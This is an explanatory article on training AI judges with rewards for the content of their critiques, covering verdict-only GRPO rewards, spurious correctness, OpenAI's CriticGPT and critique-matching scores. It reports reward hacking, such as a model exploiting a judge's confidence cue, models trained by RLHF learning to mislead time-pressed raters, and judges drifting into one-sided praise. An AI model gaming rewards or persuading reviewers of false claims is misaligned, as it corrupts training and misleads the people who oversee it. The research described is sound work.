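# Rewarding AI judges for the content of their critiques, not only their verdicts

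## What a verdict-only reward leaves unsupervised

In the training of language models, a judge is a language model that reads a request and two candidate responses, writes a critique explaining its reasons, and ends with a verdict on which response is better. Developers use judges where no answer key exists. A program can check a sum or run code, but it cannot check whether a story holds its reader's attention or a letter of condolence strikes the right tone. Research papers also call a judge a generative reward model (GenRM or GRM), to distinguish it from the older scalar reward model, which outputs only a single number for a response.

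In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Zongqi Wang, Rui Wang and colleagues (2026) ask their judge to put a brief summary of its reasons in one marked field and a single-letter verdict in another. A few lines of code can check the letter against the correct one, but grading the prose takes a person or another model. This largely explains why training has mostly rewarded the verdict alone.

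Writing the critique first seems to improve the verdict. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Zhilin Wang, Jiaqi Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained generative and scalar reward models on the same human preferences. Their best generative models scored 84.2% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench, two tests of picking the better response, against 82.4% and 73.7% for their best scalar models. The critiques may not account for the whole difference, because the generative models started from a different base model that already reasoned at length before answering. Attempts to train them from the scalar models' base had failed.

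### From verdict to reward

Verdicts matter because developers use them to train other models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company did this for Beam, a large open-weight model. It took public questions on general knowledge and everyday advice and fixed an anchor for each, a response from another model that had passed accuracy checks. During training, Beam answered the question, and a judge compared its answer with the anchor on nine attributes, including correctness, coverage, focus and tone. The judge returned one of five levels, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured, and each level corresponded to a number between 0 and 1 that served as the main reward. Reflection AI also tried scoring answers one at a time, but scores for answers to the same question bunched in about a quarter of the available range.

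Other set-ups have no anchor and compare a model's answers with each other. In one method that *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) uses as a baseline, the judge compares every pair of answers to the same question, and each answer's share of wins becomes its reward. Zongqi Wang and colleagues run a double-elimination tournament instead. Both methods compute the reward for the model in training from the judge's verdicts alone and discard whatever the judge wrote before reaching them.

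Even when a judge's verdicts, and therefore its rewards, are right, its critique matters because the model in training drifts towards whatever the judge favours. A judge that reaches the right verdict through a surface cue will be right only as long as that cue correlates with quality. Reflection AI met this problem in a part of Beam's training meant to teach the model to admit ignorance. The judge inferred confidence from an answer's wording, and Beam learned to exploit that. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure. The company collected fresh human ratings every two weeks to catch such drift in Beam's conversational answers.

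### Training a judge on preference labels

AI judges are usually trained on preference labels, which record which of two responses people preferred. HelpSteer3, a dataset from Zhilin Wang and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA, contains 40,476 such comparisons across general conversation, science, code and thirteen languages other than English. Three to five annotators rated each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and explained their preference in 10 to 50 words. They could search the internet but could not use language models. The team kept the three annotations that agreed most, discarded the comparison if those three differed by more than two points, and otherwise averaged them. Agreement among annotators, computed after this filtering, is therefore high, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect.

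HelpSteer3 is unusual because it includes written reasons. Most preference datasets contain only labels, which are enough for a verdict-only reward, where the judge earns 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not.

The most common way of training on that reward is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The judge writes several judgements of the same pair (eight, in the work of Zongqi Wang and colleagues), each with its own critique and verdict. Each judgement $i$ gets a reward $R_i$, and the algorithm measures it against the group:

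$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. A judgement with a positive advantage $\hat{A}_i$ becomes more likely in future, one with a negative advantage less likely, and two further devices keep each update small. Suppose six of the eight verdicts are right. The average is 0.75, so each right judgement gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. The algorithm applies that figure to every token of the judgement alike. A critique that found the decisive error and a critique that admired the bullet points both get +0.58 throughout, provided both end in the right letter. If all eight verdicts are right, every reward equals the average and the judge learns nothing from the pair, however unequal the eight critiques.

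Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works without a numerical reward. It takes a better and a worse output for the same input and shifts the model's probabilities towards the better one. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a judge this way in *Judging the Justification*. They collected eight judgements of each comparison from two different models and chose a better and a worse one. If pairs are chosen only by whether the verdict is correct, each pair must contain a right verdict and a wrong one, so eight right verdicts again provide nothing to train on.

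Sun and colleagues put the gap in a formula. Write $x$ for the request with its two responses, $c$ for the critique and $v^*$ for the right verdict. The judge's expected reward is then simply its probability of reaching $v^*$, which one can expand over all the critiques it might write:

$$\pi(v^* \mid x) = \sum_c \pi(c \mid x)\,\pi(v^* \mid c, x)$$

Two judges with the same total on the left side of the expansion earn the same reward, even if their critiques have nothing in common. The expansion also shows that if good critiques make the right verdict more likely, rewarding the verdict will indirectly favour good critiques without anyone having to grade them. This largely works for mathematics, but judging two responses differs from mathematics in one important respect.

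### Right half the time by guessing

A mathematics problem may have any number as its answer, and a model that reasons badly will almost never reach the correct one by luck, so a correct answer is strong evidence of sound reasoning. A correct verdict is weaker evidence, because a judge has only two answers to choose from. If a judge finds the real reason for the preference in 60 comparisons out of 100 and tosses a coin in the other 40, it will get about 80 verdicts right, 20 of them by luck. A quarter of its full rewards then go to critiques that missed the real reason. Response order doesn't help identify the guesses either. In HelpSteer3, the average preference is −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3, so neither the first nor the second response has a general advantage.

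Zongqi Wang and colleagues, who make this argument, point out that people who train models on mathematics already know the problem from multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which they discard or rewrite as fill-in-the-blank questions. Neither is possible when the task is to compare two responses.

They also measured how often this happens. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, all the models they tested very rarely combined a correct answer with an invalid solution. A correct verdict with a flawed critique, called spurious correctness, was much more common on HelpSteer3. The critique was flawed in 26.10% of correct verdicts from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44.24% from a version of RM-R1, a specialised judge with seven billion parameters. The first two are general-purpose models from 2025 that their makers have since replaced.

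When a judge's critique was flawed, its verdict was right about as often as a guess would be, by a rough estimate from the HelpSteer3 accuracies in the same paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 82.07% of the time. In 1,000 comparisons, that makes about 821 right verdicts, 214 of them with flawed critiques, and 179 wrong ones. Zongqi Wang and colleagues found that nearly all wrong verdicts come with flawed critiques, so about 393 critiques were flawed, and 54% of those came with right verdicts. The same calculation gives 58% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 45% for RM-R1.

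A critique counted as flawed if Gemini 2.5 Pro found it had low similarity to the reasons the human annotators had written, though the paper states no cut-off. Nobody checked whether the critiques were true, so a judge could name a real and serious defect and still fail if the annotators had used their 50 words on something else. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded its own critiques along with those of other models. The researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand, and Gemini's comparison of the main arguments agreed with them on 45. That is reassuring, but the sample is small, and the true error rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. These limitations make the exact percentages somewhat uncertain, but it is harder for them to explain the contrast with mathematics, which the two-answer argument predicts.

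### An advertisement for Tips

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Binghai Wang, Yantao Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, taken from HelpSteer3, of a correct verdict with an empty critique. A user asks for powerful ads for something called Tips, built on the idea of playing your game in advance to relieve stress, and adds "count limit 100".

Response A offers four slogans that urge the reader to play a game ahead of time and beat the tension. Each ends in a pair of hashtags, and none mentions Tips. Response B opens with a heading that promises ads of under 100 characters. It then gives three options, each with a label for its style ("benefit-focused", for instance), and each presents Tips by name as a quick cure for stress. The annotators preferred B. Their reasons come down to four points:

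1. Response A leaves out the product's name, and B includes it.
2. Response A uses hashtags, which do not suit an advertisement.
3. Response A breaks the limit of 100 characters if the hashtags count, and B stays within it.
4. Response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance, which the user had asked for.

The fourth point is a criticism of B, the winner. People can prefer a response and still find fault with it, and a critique that only praised B would miss that point. Establishing the third point requires counting characters. All four of A's slogans fit within 100 characters without their hashtags, but only one does with them.

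OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini chose B, in agreement with the annotators. Its reasons included that B explicitly presents its ads as under 100 characters while A never mentions a limit, that B's emoji add appeal, and that B labels its options clearly while A runs them together. Binghai Wang and colleagues compared its reasons with the four human points and found that it had made none of them. The first reason comes near the third point and shows the failure best, because o3-mini accepted the claim in B's heading without measuring anything. The larger model o3, given the same pair, also chose B and made three of the four points: A breaks the limit, A never names Tips, and B drops the "in advance" idea.

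A verdict-only reward gives both models a score of 1, and would still do so if o3-mini were the judge in another training run. A model trained in that run could earn its reward by putting "under 100 characters" at the top and writing ads of any length below. Verdict-only training can also make critiques worse, as Binghai Wang and colleagues found.

### What else one could reward

What to reward instead is less obvious, because "a good critique" covers several properties, and o3-mini's critique has only some of them. It might well win the approval of a reader in a hurry, because it is fluent and ends with the right winner. It scores zero on agreement with a reference critique, the test that Binghai Wang and colleagues applied. But it is accurate in saying that A does not mention a limit and that B labels its options. It also quotes evidence, repeating the words of B's heading exactly.

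The critique's claims could all be true and still not be enough to justify the verdict. A user who named a product and set a limit would be unlikely to choose between two sets of ads based on emoji and labels. Sun and colleagues call this property decision support and treat it as something to score separately from whether the claims are sound and whether they cover the issues that matter. The last property is causal dependence, meaning whether o3-mini would have chosen differently if its critique had been different. Reading the critique cannot establish this, because a model may pick a winner first and find its reasons afterwards.

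## Critiques written and rated by people: CriticGPT

The most direct way to find out whether a critique is good is to ask people. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI used this approach to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews computer code. CriticGPT reads one question and one answer, quotes the passages it finds fault with, and comments on each. It gives no verdict, so it is not a judge.

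OpenAI designed CriticGPT for the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers the reward model scores highly. RLHF depends on people rating answers accurately, and ChatGPT's mistakes were becoming subtle enough for them to miss.

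In one example, a user asks for a function that only opens files inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir". CriticGPT quotes that line and points out that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. For example, the code would accept a file in "/safedir-old".

### Origins in summarisation

CriticGPT grew out of earlier OpenAI work on summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) collected human-written critiques of summaries and trained models to imitate them. They then asked labellers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Labellers who could see up to eight model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who saw none.

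Labellers might have listed more criticisms only because they were copying the model's mistakes. To check, the team had some writers produce misleading summaries with a hard-to-detect flaw and record what it was. Labellers found the flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers also judged the labellers' criticisms, and accepted 71% of those made with help as valid and 73% of those made without. The extra criticisms were therefore about as sound as the rest. CriticGPT also used planted flaws, but replaced imitation with a reward based on people's ratings.

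### Planting a bug

OpenAI's contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. To keep the bugs hard to find, they ran an existing critic on the altered code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although OpenAI did not strictly enforce this requirement.

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made up of the contractor's own bug descriptions. For each critique, the contractor answered these questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

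- Does it include the inserted bug?
- Does it miss any other clear and severe problem?
- Does it contain a nitpick, meaning a trivial complaint?
- Does it contain a fake problem?
- How concise is it?
- How good is it overall, compared with the others?

With an inserted bug, the contractor knows one fault that a good critique must mention. Without it, a contractor may be unable to tell whether an obscure complaint is right, may not notice what a critique has missed, and may reward style instead. Many ordinary answers also have no serious fault. Contractors agreed more about whether a critique included the inserted bug than about any other question. On ordinary low-rated code with no known bug, they often disagreed even about which of two critiques was better. Critics that OpenAI trained without inserted bugs did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, though GPT-4 rather than people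 graded that comparison.

The bug description works as a reference critique with a single point. The contractor can use it to check whether a critique found that bug, but has no reference for checking any other problems the critique lists.

### Rewarding and searching

OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall rankings and used it as a critique grader, a model that scores critiques during training. It then trained CriticGPT to score highly on this grader, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm from which GRPO derives. The reward did not include the separate ratings for fake problems and nitpicks, so an invented bug lowered CriticGPT's reward only if it made contractors rank the whole critique lower.

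Training made CriticGPT cautious. Its comments were more often right than ChatGPT's, but on natural bugs its critiques could be less thorough. OpenAI made up for this with a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, which runs each time CriticGPT writes a critique:

1. The program adds the marker that opens a quotation, which forces CriticGPT to pick a passage of the code and comment on it. It samples four continuations.
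2. The reward model scores the four, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program adds the marker again to each of the two, forcing another quotation, and samples four continuations of each. It repeats this until it has completed four rounds.
4. From all 28 critiques (four from the first round and eight from each of the others), it picks the one with the highest value of

$$r(c) + \lambda\,h(c)$$

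where $r(c)$ is the reward model's score for critique $c$, $h(c)$ is the number of passages it highlights, and $\lambda$ is the value placed on each extra highlight. Suppose a critique with three highlights scores 1.2 and one with five scores 0.9. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the totals are 1.5 and 1.4, and the shorter critique wins. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, they are 1.8 and 1.9, and the longer one wins. OpenAI could therefore choose between thoroughness and fewer false alarms without retraining anything. Its standard setting gave four highlights on average. Forcing pushes the critic past the point where it would have stopped, however, and only the reward model's score then discourages it from inventing faults.

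### Against paid reviewers

For comparison, contractors wrote critiques of their own. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, took about fifty minutes over each critique, and could run the code. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. On natural bugs, meaning mistakes by ChatGPT that an earlier contractor had caught, the results were as follows:

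| Comparison | Preferred the first | 69% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Person with CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

The usual 95% intervals would be nearly twice as wide, but all three would still exclude 50%. The first and third rows both round to 63%, so the same figure appears for CriticGPT against people in the abstract by McAleese and colleagues and for CriticGPT against ChatGPT in OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024).

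Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques of code with inserted bugs to human ones more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of these bugs than the human reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to people making fewer comments, but also to people not knowing particular Python libraries well and to the difficulty of the bugs. They estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much initial training to miss as few inserted bugs as CriticGPT did without the search.

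People did much better at avoiding false alarms. The paper shows the rates only in charts, but the order is clear. ChatGPT produced the most invented bugs and nitpicks, followed by CriticGPT, then people working with CriticGPT, and finally people alone, who produced the fewest by a wide margin. CriticGPT's makers said its rate was still quite high even after training.

In the combined condition, contractors started from a review prefilled with CriticGPT's comments. They often deleted comments and less often added any. This removed some false alarms and left the critiques about as thorough as CriticGPT's own. Raters chose the team's critiques over an unaided person's about as often as they chose CriticGPT's. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, in *Human-AI Complementarity*, count this as a failure to beat the AI alone. McAleese and colleagues count it as a success, because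 for a given level of thoroughness the team invented fewer problems. Whether the team did better than the AI alone depends on how much harm false alarms do.

OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on a large number of ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer along with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors re-rated answers rated flawless without seeing critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

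CriticGPT clearly found real errors this way, but the gap between 24% and 6% probably overstates its contribution. The 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were already more likely to be bad. The contractors who gave those ratings had also just read an argument for lowering them.

### Persuasive mistakes

People can approve of a false critique. In the "/safedir" example, CriticGPT also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, though the user had not asked to write to them, and ended by writing that all these issues must be fixed. OpenAI acknowledges that contractors sometimes rate answers wrongly after seeing problems CriticGPT invented.

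Experiments on fact-checking suggest how large this effect can be. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports that people judged only 35% of claims correctly when they read a wrong explanation from ChatGPT. On the same claims, people were right 49% of the time without help and 54% of the time when given retrieved passages instead.

Jain and colleagues showed raters different parts of an AI assistant's output. Raters who saw its reasoning and judgements did worse than unaided raters when the assistant was wrong. Raters who saw only its search results and quoted evidence improved from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant was right, and did no worse when it was wrong. CriticGPT's critiques contain both kinds of material, since they highlight a line that is in the code and add CriticGPT's own reasoning that the line is a bug.

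A critique also gives only the case against an answer, and adding the case for it may help. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people answers to hard science and mathematics problems, and half of the answers were wrong. An explanation arguing that the answer was right raised acceptance from 57.3% to 66.0%. Arguments on both sides left acceptance at 57.3% but raised the share of correct judgements from 53.8% to 60.4%. The gain in correct judgements is tentative because each group had only 25 people, and Jain and colleagues found that two opposing AI arguments neither helped nor hurt their raters.

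Rewarding approval could make the problem worse by selecting for persuasion. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to produce answers that people would approve of. The models got no better at their tasks, but people working under time limits accepted wrong answers at a rate 24.1% higher on reading questions and 18.3% higher on programming problems. The study tested answers rather than critiques, and contractors found fewer invented bugs in CriticGPT's critiques than in ChatGPT's. But any invented bug that convinced a contractor would have been counted as real.

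Newer models still trade accuracy for coverage when they review human work. The survey *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a study in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of 82 papers from the Nature family of journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported criticisms, against 48.2% for the top-rated human review, but its individual criticisms were less often correct.

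### Inserted and natural bugs

A critic trained on inserted bugs learns to find the kinds of bug that people think to insert. McAleese and colleagues found that, before they added the search, CriticGPT did relatively better on inserted bugs than on natural ones and had learned not to mention many kinds of error that contractors rarely inserted. The inserted bugs were also more severe and harder for people to spot, partly because the natural bugs were all ones that someone had already caught.

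How much inserted bugs distort the results depends on how they are made. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI reviewers on hardware designs, twelve models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 inserted ones. The inserted bugs were mechanical changes, such as a flipped comparison, and were much cruder than those OpenAI's contractors made. More carefully made bugs can be very hard to tell from real ones. Experienced Python programmers who tried to distinguish the synthetic bugs in *SWE-Synth* (2025) from real ones were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing.

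However, a collection of natural-looking bugs can still have the wrong mixture. *BugPilot* (2025) found that bugs coding agents introduced by accident during ordinary development were more efficient training data than bugs they inserted on purpose.

Natural errors are also harder to identify than inserted ones. A contractor who inserts a bug knows that it is one, but whether a natural oddity is a bug may depend on what the user wanted. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) gave a recent AI reviewer short functions that had passed the visible tests. Over eight readings, the reviewer flagged 30.0% of the functions that failed a hidden set of tests and 16.0% of the correct ones. This reviewer and two others all missed 57 of the faulty functions. Two AI raters judged that the faults in 44 of these depended on behaviour the instructions had never specified. The ratings were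 made after the fact, but they suggest that human contractors would often have disagreed about these functions too.

### Code reviewers since CriticGPT

OpenAI's later code reviewer puts avoiding false alarms first. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, say that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". CriticGPT saw only short pieces of code, whereas its successor can search a whole project and run programs. It should make a comment only if the expected benefit is positive:

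$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}} > 0$$

The $C$ terms are the harm avoided by catching the problem, the effort of checking the comment, and the harm done by a false alarm. Suppose the terms for checking and for a false alarm are 1 and 3. If catching a bug is worth 10, the reviewer should mention it when at least 31% sure of it, but if catching it is worth only 2, the reviewer should be at least 80% sure. CriticGPT's search added the same bonus for every highlight, however serious the fault, so any adjustment for severity had to come from the reward model's score.

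Trębacz and colleagues report that programmers change their code after 52.7% of the new reviewer's comments. This still measures approval, and people can act on a false comment, but changing code takes more conviction than ticking a box. The team also warns against using one reviewer for every purpose. When OpenAI trains models to write code, it prefers automated checks that catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise false alarms that would drive human users away.

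Other systems get their ratings from different sources. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025) describes a system that turns developers' reactions to AI code reviews (a thumbs up or down and any comments) into one-sentence critiques for training a judge of reviews. *ExecuCritic* (2026) ties a critic's reward to the result of running the code, which confident wording can't change. But this requires a test for every training problem.

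*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) uses a method that needs no test. People write critiques of a model's video captions, and each critique must guide the model to an acceptable final caption. If a critique omits an error or describes it wrongly, that flaw is likely to show up in the revised caption.

### From critique to verdict

CriticGPT's critiques can affect a verdict only through a human reader. McAleese and colleagues mostly assume that readers judge an answer better when they see more of its problems, but they tested this directly in one set of experiments. For difficult programming-contest problems, they paired a solution that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the right one without running the code, and some saw a model-written critique of each solution. The critiques made no significant difference.

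The test put the critic at a disadvantage. OpenAI had to sample many solutions to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart, yet the critic, an early version without the search, got only one attempt at each solution. A stronger critic might have helped. Still, a judge's task is to choose between two responses, and this was the paper's only test of whether critiques improved that choice. Saunders and colleagues had also started with a comparison task and found it harder to work with than listing flaws. In their main experiment, seeing critiques lowered labellers' average rating of model-written summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. There were no correct ratings to compare against, so it is unclear whether the lower ratings were more accurate.

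CriticGPT's reward did not depend on what readers did after reading a critique. A critique that changed no later verdict, or made one worse, could still get the highest rating from a contractor. A critique's effect on its reader is easier to measure when the reader is a model with a task to complete. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trains small critics to advise coding agents and compares the agents' performance with and without a critic.

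## Agreement with a human reference critique

OpenAI's contractors rated existing critiques, but a judge keeps writing new ones during training. Zongqi Wang and colleagues had 36,255 training comparisons from HelpSteer3. With eight judgements per comparison, a single pass produces about 290,000 critiques, far more than people could rate. People can instead write reference critiques once, before training starts, explaining why they preferred one response. A critique grader then compares each new critique with the reference.

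Two teams at Alibaba have trained judges in this way on HelpSteer3's written reasons. Binghai Wang and colleagues count how many separate human points a critique recovers and how early it lists them. Zongqi Wang and colleagues' method, RM-NLHF, uses a grader that checks only whether a critique shares enough of the human critique's core arguments.

### Splitting human reasons into points

The raw reasons in HelpSteer3 are hard to compare because the three annotators repeat each other, contradict each other, and write things like "Response 2 is better". Binghai Wang and colleagues told GPT-5 to turn each set of reasons into a list of separate points, keeping specific complaints, merging duplicates, dropping statements on which the annotators conflicted, and adding nothing. The team kept comparisons that gave three to seven points, because longer or shorter lists tended to come from poor feedback.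 The test set has 1,000 comparisons, 250 from each of HelpSteer3's four areas, with an average of 4.37 points each. The team read 93 of the lists and found them faithful to the original reasons.

GPT-5 also had to keep only problems, so the reference leaves out most of the praise. In the advertisement example, all four human points describe a fault in one of the responses. This omission affects several of the results below.

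### Matching the points

The judge lists its reasons from most to least important and then gives its verdict. For each point in the human list, a second model looks for the judge's best matching reason and scores the match from 0 to 1. A full score requires the same complaint with its key details, and a vague or contradictory reason scores 0. In one comparison of two stories, the annotators complained that a response named a dragon Hinata when another character already had that name. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote only that the response "has a Hinata dragon", which earned 0.25.

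Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human point, and each human point only one reason. Otherwise a broad complaint such as "A ignores the instructions" could count as finding the missing product name, the hashtags and the broken limit all at once. For one comparison with a set $H$ of human points, the score is

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} s_{ij}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score for matching human point $i$ with the judge's reason $j$, and $\pi$ is any set of pairs that obeys the one-to-one rule. The average over all comparisons is rationale consistency. It is a form of recall, meaning that it measures how much of the reference the judge found and ignores whatever else the judge wrote. In tests, Binghai Wang and colleagues therefore make every judge give the same number of reasons, for example five.

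The best of the 19 models tested reached only about 0.4. That score is hard to judge without knowing how many of these points a second group of annotators would have recovered. Comparisons between models are easier to interpret. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the right response about as often as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

Binghai Wang and colleagues call this pattern "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually means that a model hides its real goals by behaving well during training. Wang and colleagues use it for spurious correctness, in which a judge is right for the wrong reasons but isn't necessarily hiding anything.

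### Average precision and F1

For training, Binghai Wang and colleagues replace recall with average precision, which also depends on the order of the reasons:

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k} P@k \cdot h_k$$

Here $h_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches a human point and 0 otherwise, and $P@k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match. In the advertisement example, o3 made three of the four human points. If those were its first three reasons, $P@k$ is 1 for each and the score is $(1+1+1)/4 = 0.75$. If they came second, third and fifth, the score is $(1/2 + 2/3 + 3/5)/4 \approx 0.44$. The judge therefore scores higher when it lists the matching reasons first.

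Zongqi Wang and colleagues use F1, which ignores order but takes account of unmatched claims. GPT-5 mini counts the core arguments in the judge's critique and in the human one, where a core argument is a reason strong enough to justify the verdict alone. It then counts the matches, which must agree in meaning and be about the same response. With $m$ matches, $n$ core arguments from the judge and $r$ from the annotators, precision is $m/n$, recall is $m/r$, and

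$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{n + r}$$

The critique earns a fixed bonus if F1 is above 0.5 and none otherwise. Both teams reward a critique only when the verdict is right.

The table applies both scores to the advertisement example, on the assumption that every reason counts as a core argument.

| Critique | Average precision | F1 | RM-NLHF bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three matches, at ranks 1, 2 and 3 | 0.75 | 0.86 | Yes |
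| Five reasons, with matches at ranks 2, 3 and 5 | 0.44 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Three matches, then nine unmatched claims | 0.75 | 0.375 | No |
| One match and nothing else | 0.25 | 0.40 | No |
| No matches, like o3-mini's critique | 0 | 0 | No |

The third row shows a weakness in average precision. An unmatched claim lowers the score only by pushing later matches down the list, so unmatched claims after the last match don't affect it. Nine extra claims leave average precision at 0.75, while precision falls to 3/12 and F1 to 0.375. If the last of the nine happened to match the fourth human point, average precision would rise to 0.83. Training on this score therefore encourages a judge to keep adding claims for as long as it has room, whether or not they are any good. Binghai Wang and colleagues fixed the number of reasons in their tests but not in training, so their test results cannot show whether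 the lists grew during training.

F1 removes that incentive, but the threshold discards much of what F1 measures. A judge with three matches can add four unmatched claims and still get the bonus, with an F1 of 6/11, or about 0.55. A judge with only two matches and no other claims also gets it.

The threshold can also penalize a critique for making other arguments besides naming a fatal error. If the human critique identifies a critical factual error, a harmful statement or a basic misunderstanding, the grader uses only that problem as the reference. A critique that names the fatal error and adds one other core argument has an F1 of 0.67. With two other core arguments, F1 is exactly 0.5, and the critique loses its bonus even if everything in it is true.

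### How the critiques changed

Binghai Wang and colleagues compared judges trained with and without the critique reward, keeping everything else the same. They measured rationale consistency on their HelpSteer3 test set and on 207 creative-writing comparisons, for which a different group of annotators had given reasons.

| Training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2505 | 0.2385 |
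| Verdict-only reward | 0.2108 | 0.1677 |
| With critique reward | 0.3718 | 0.2526 |

HelpSteer3 averages 4.37 points per comparison, so the scores in its column mean that the judges recovered roughly 1.1, 0.9 and 1.6 of them. The rise to 0.3718 mainly shows that training increased what it rewarded. The team turned all of HelpSteer3's reasons into training material, and the paper does not say whether the team held back the 1,000 test comparisons.

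Little of that gain carried over to creative writing, where the critique reward raised rationale consistency by only 0.014 over the untrained judge. With 207 comparisons, that difference could easily be chance. The critique reward mainly prevented the 0.07 drop that came with verdict-only training.

That drop is the more surprising result, because a verdict-only reward doesn't penalise good critiques. During training, the two judges earned almost the same reward for their verdicts, but the verdict-only judge's critiques kept getting worse, and their average precision ended about 24% below the other judge's. Binghai Wang and colleagues think the judge stopped checking carefully because relying on easier cues earned nearly as much reward.

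The judge trained only on verdicts also began to praise the winner instead of comparing the two responses. DeepSeek-R1 labelled 17.76% of the judges' reasons as one-sided praise before training, 61.97% after verdict-only training, and 0.05% after training with the critique reward. Zongqi Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their judges' vocabulary. Their verdict-only judge relied on words like "comprehensive" and "clear", and used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs across the HelpSteer3 validation set. The judge trained with a critique reward used 4,436, and more often wrote "incorrect" or "unusable".

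The fall to 0.05% is less impressive than it looks. The references list almost only faults, so praise rarely matches them, and a judge can raise its score by rewording praise for one response as a complaint about the other. Wording may also explain some of the decline in rationale consistency. In one published example, a user wanted a list of moves for a character in the game Streets of Rage. The annotators complained that Response B had no "Unique Abilities" section. The verdict-only judge received no credit for writing that Response A included all the required sections, though this is nearly the same observation.

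The judges did differ on the other two complaints, which were that B called the game "streets of anger" and formatted its lists inconsistently. The verdict-only judge noticed neither, while the judge trained with the critique reward found all three faults.

### Whether the judges got better

RM-Bench and JudgeBench test the judges against verdicts based on checkable answers or deliberately inserted errors, rather than on the judgments of HelpSteer3's annotators. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

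| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | With critique | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | With critique | 87.1 | 82.0 |

Binghai Wang and colleagues sum this up as an average gain of 5%. They also write that both judges gained more than 7 points on JudgeBench, but in their table the larger one gained 6.3. The JudgeBench scores are consistent with a test of 350 pairs, so the gains amount to 32 more correct verdicts for the smaller judge and 22 for the larger. With so few pairs, the margin of error on each gain is about 6 points, so the smaller judge's gain is fairly secure and the larger one's is borderline.

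The team then used both versions of the larger judge to train another language model, starting from a lightly fine-tuned Qwen-30B-A3B-Base. They tested the results on Arena Hard v2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline.

| Model | Hard prompts (%) | Creative writing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.61 (−1.6/+1.3) | 41.12 (−2.3/+2.2) |
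| Trained with the verdict-only judge | 19.10 (−1.6/+1.8) | 62.00 (−1.7/+1.6) |
| Trained with the critique-rewarded judge | 21.22 (−1.6/+2.2) | 69.08 (−1.6/+1.9) |

On hard prompts, the intervals for the two trained models overlap, so the 2-point advantage may not be real. The 7-point advantage in creative writing is well outside the intervals. Binghai Wang and colleagues suggest that creative requests often contain requirements, such as a strict length, that a careless judge lets a model ignore.

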